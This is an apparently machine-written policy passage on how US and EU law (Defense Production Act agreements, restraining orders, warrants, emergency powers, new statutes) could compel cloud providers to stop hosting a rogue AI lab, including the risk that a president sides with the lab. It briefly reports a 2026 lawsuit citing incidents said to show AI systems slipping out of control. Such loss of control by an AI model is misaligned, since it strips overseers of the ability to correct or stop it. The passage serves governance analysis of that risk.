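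The best existing antitrust exemption is probably section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defence supplies. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors when there may be a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a legal defence against antitrust claims and, in an emergency, against some claims for breach of contract, and cloud providers would need both defences.

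Setting up such an agreement takes time. President Trump delegated the power to arrange one for COVID-19 in March 2020, and an agreement on medical supplies took effect that August. Hosts would therefore have to prepare theirs before they suspected any lab. The exemption also requires a government sponsor, so hosts could not use it if the lab had won the government over.

European law raises similar difficulties. It bans agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, but exempts some that bring wider benefits. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2002 that certain restrictions needed for a legitimate aim can fall outside the ban. In 2023 it refused to extend this to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, which can include collective boycotts. However, the European Commission can reassure companies quickly, as it did in April 2020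 when it sent a letter of comfort to drug makers that were coordinating the supply of medicines for COVID-19 patients.

### Orders that could compel hosts

A binding order would solve the antitrust problem. It would also give all the cloud providers the same reason to leave, if they expected the government to enforce it. No American law seems to have been written for a case in which a domestic lab's leaders are the danger, so officials would have to adapt an existing law.

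| Power | What it could do | How fast | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Forbid the lab, and anyone knowingly helping it, to continue | Hours or days, for 14 days at first | Someone has to persuade a judge that the law allows it |
| Criminal warrants | Let police seize servers or data | Days, after an investigation | Prosecutors need evidence of a crime |
| Defense Production Act | Direct computing capacity to defence work and away from the lab | Perhaps days | The law is meant to obtain supplies, not to cut off a customer |
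| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freeze dealings with the lab | The same day | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| A new law | Ban hosts from serving the lab | Months | Congress has to pass it |

Criminal warrants have stopped a hosted business before. On 19 January 2012, American prosecutors shut down Megaupload, a file-sharing company, two weeks after a grand jury indicted it. They seized its web addresses and searched servers it rented in Virginia. One of its hosts, Carpathia, then had to keep more than 1,000 servers that nobody was paying for, which it said cost $9,000 a day.

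A prosecutor might achieve a good deal without a warrant by writing to hosts to tell them what the lab was doing. Anyone who knowingly and intentionally helps with a crime can be guilty of it, and a host that had received such a letter could no longer claim ignorance. But a cautious lab might not yet have broken any law that a prosecutor could name.

Presidents can't easily make up for a missing law. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. Congress could provide that authority in advance. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have provided part of what would be needed. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the machines a customer was using for the most powerful models,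 but it didn't say when they would have to shut them down.

### A government that is slow, divided or on the lab's side

Congress took about seven weeks to pass the TikTok law and gave ByteDance another nine months to comply. A rogue lab might need less time than that. Officials could also disagree about the evidence, as they have about Anthropic since the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

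States and private companies can go to court when the federal government doesn't act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control. Two months earlier, President Trump had praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing." In February 2010, Microsoft obtained a restraining order from a federal court in Virginia that took 277 web addresses offline within days and cut off much of Waledac, a network of hijacked computers. A company that traced an attack on its network to a rogue lab might get a similar order against the lab's hosts.

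The most serious danger is that a president who supported the lab could use these powers to keep its hosts from leaving. The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. If the lab had such a contract, the president might order its hosts to keep supplying it. The act would protect them from damages for obeying, and the order would give a legal excuse to any that wanted to stay.

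A law could guard against this by taking the decision away from the president. It might require hosts to suspend a lab whenever an independent inspector certified that the lab had refused an inspection, and let states and private companies sue hosts that did not comply. But judges depend on officials to enforce their orders, and a lab that controlled those officials could ignore both the inspector and the court. The hosts would then have to decide for themselves whether to switch off the machines.
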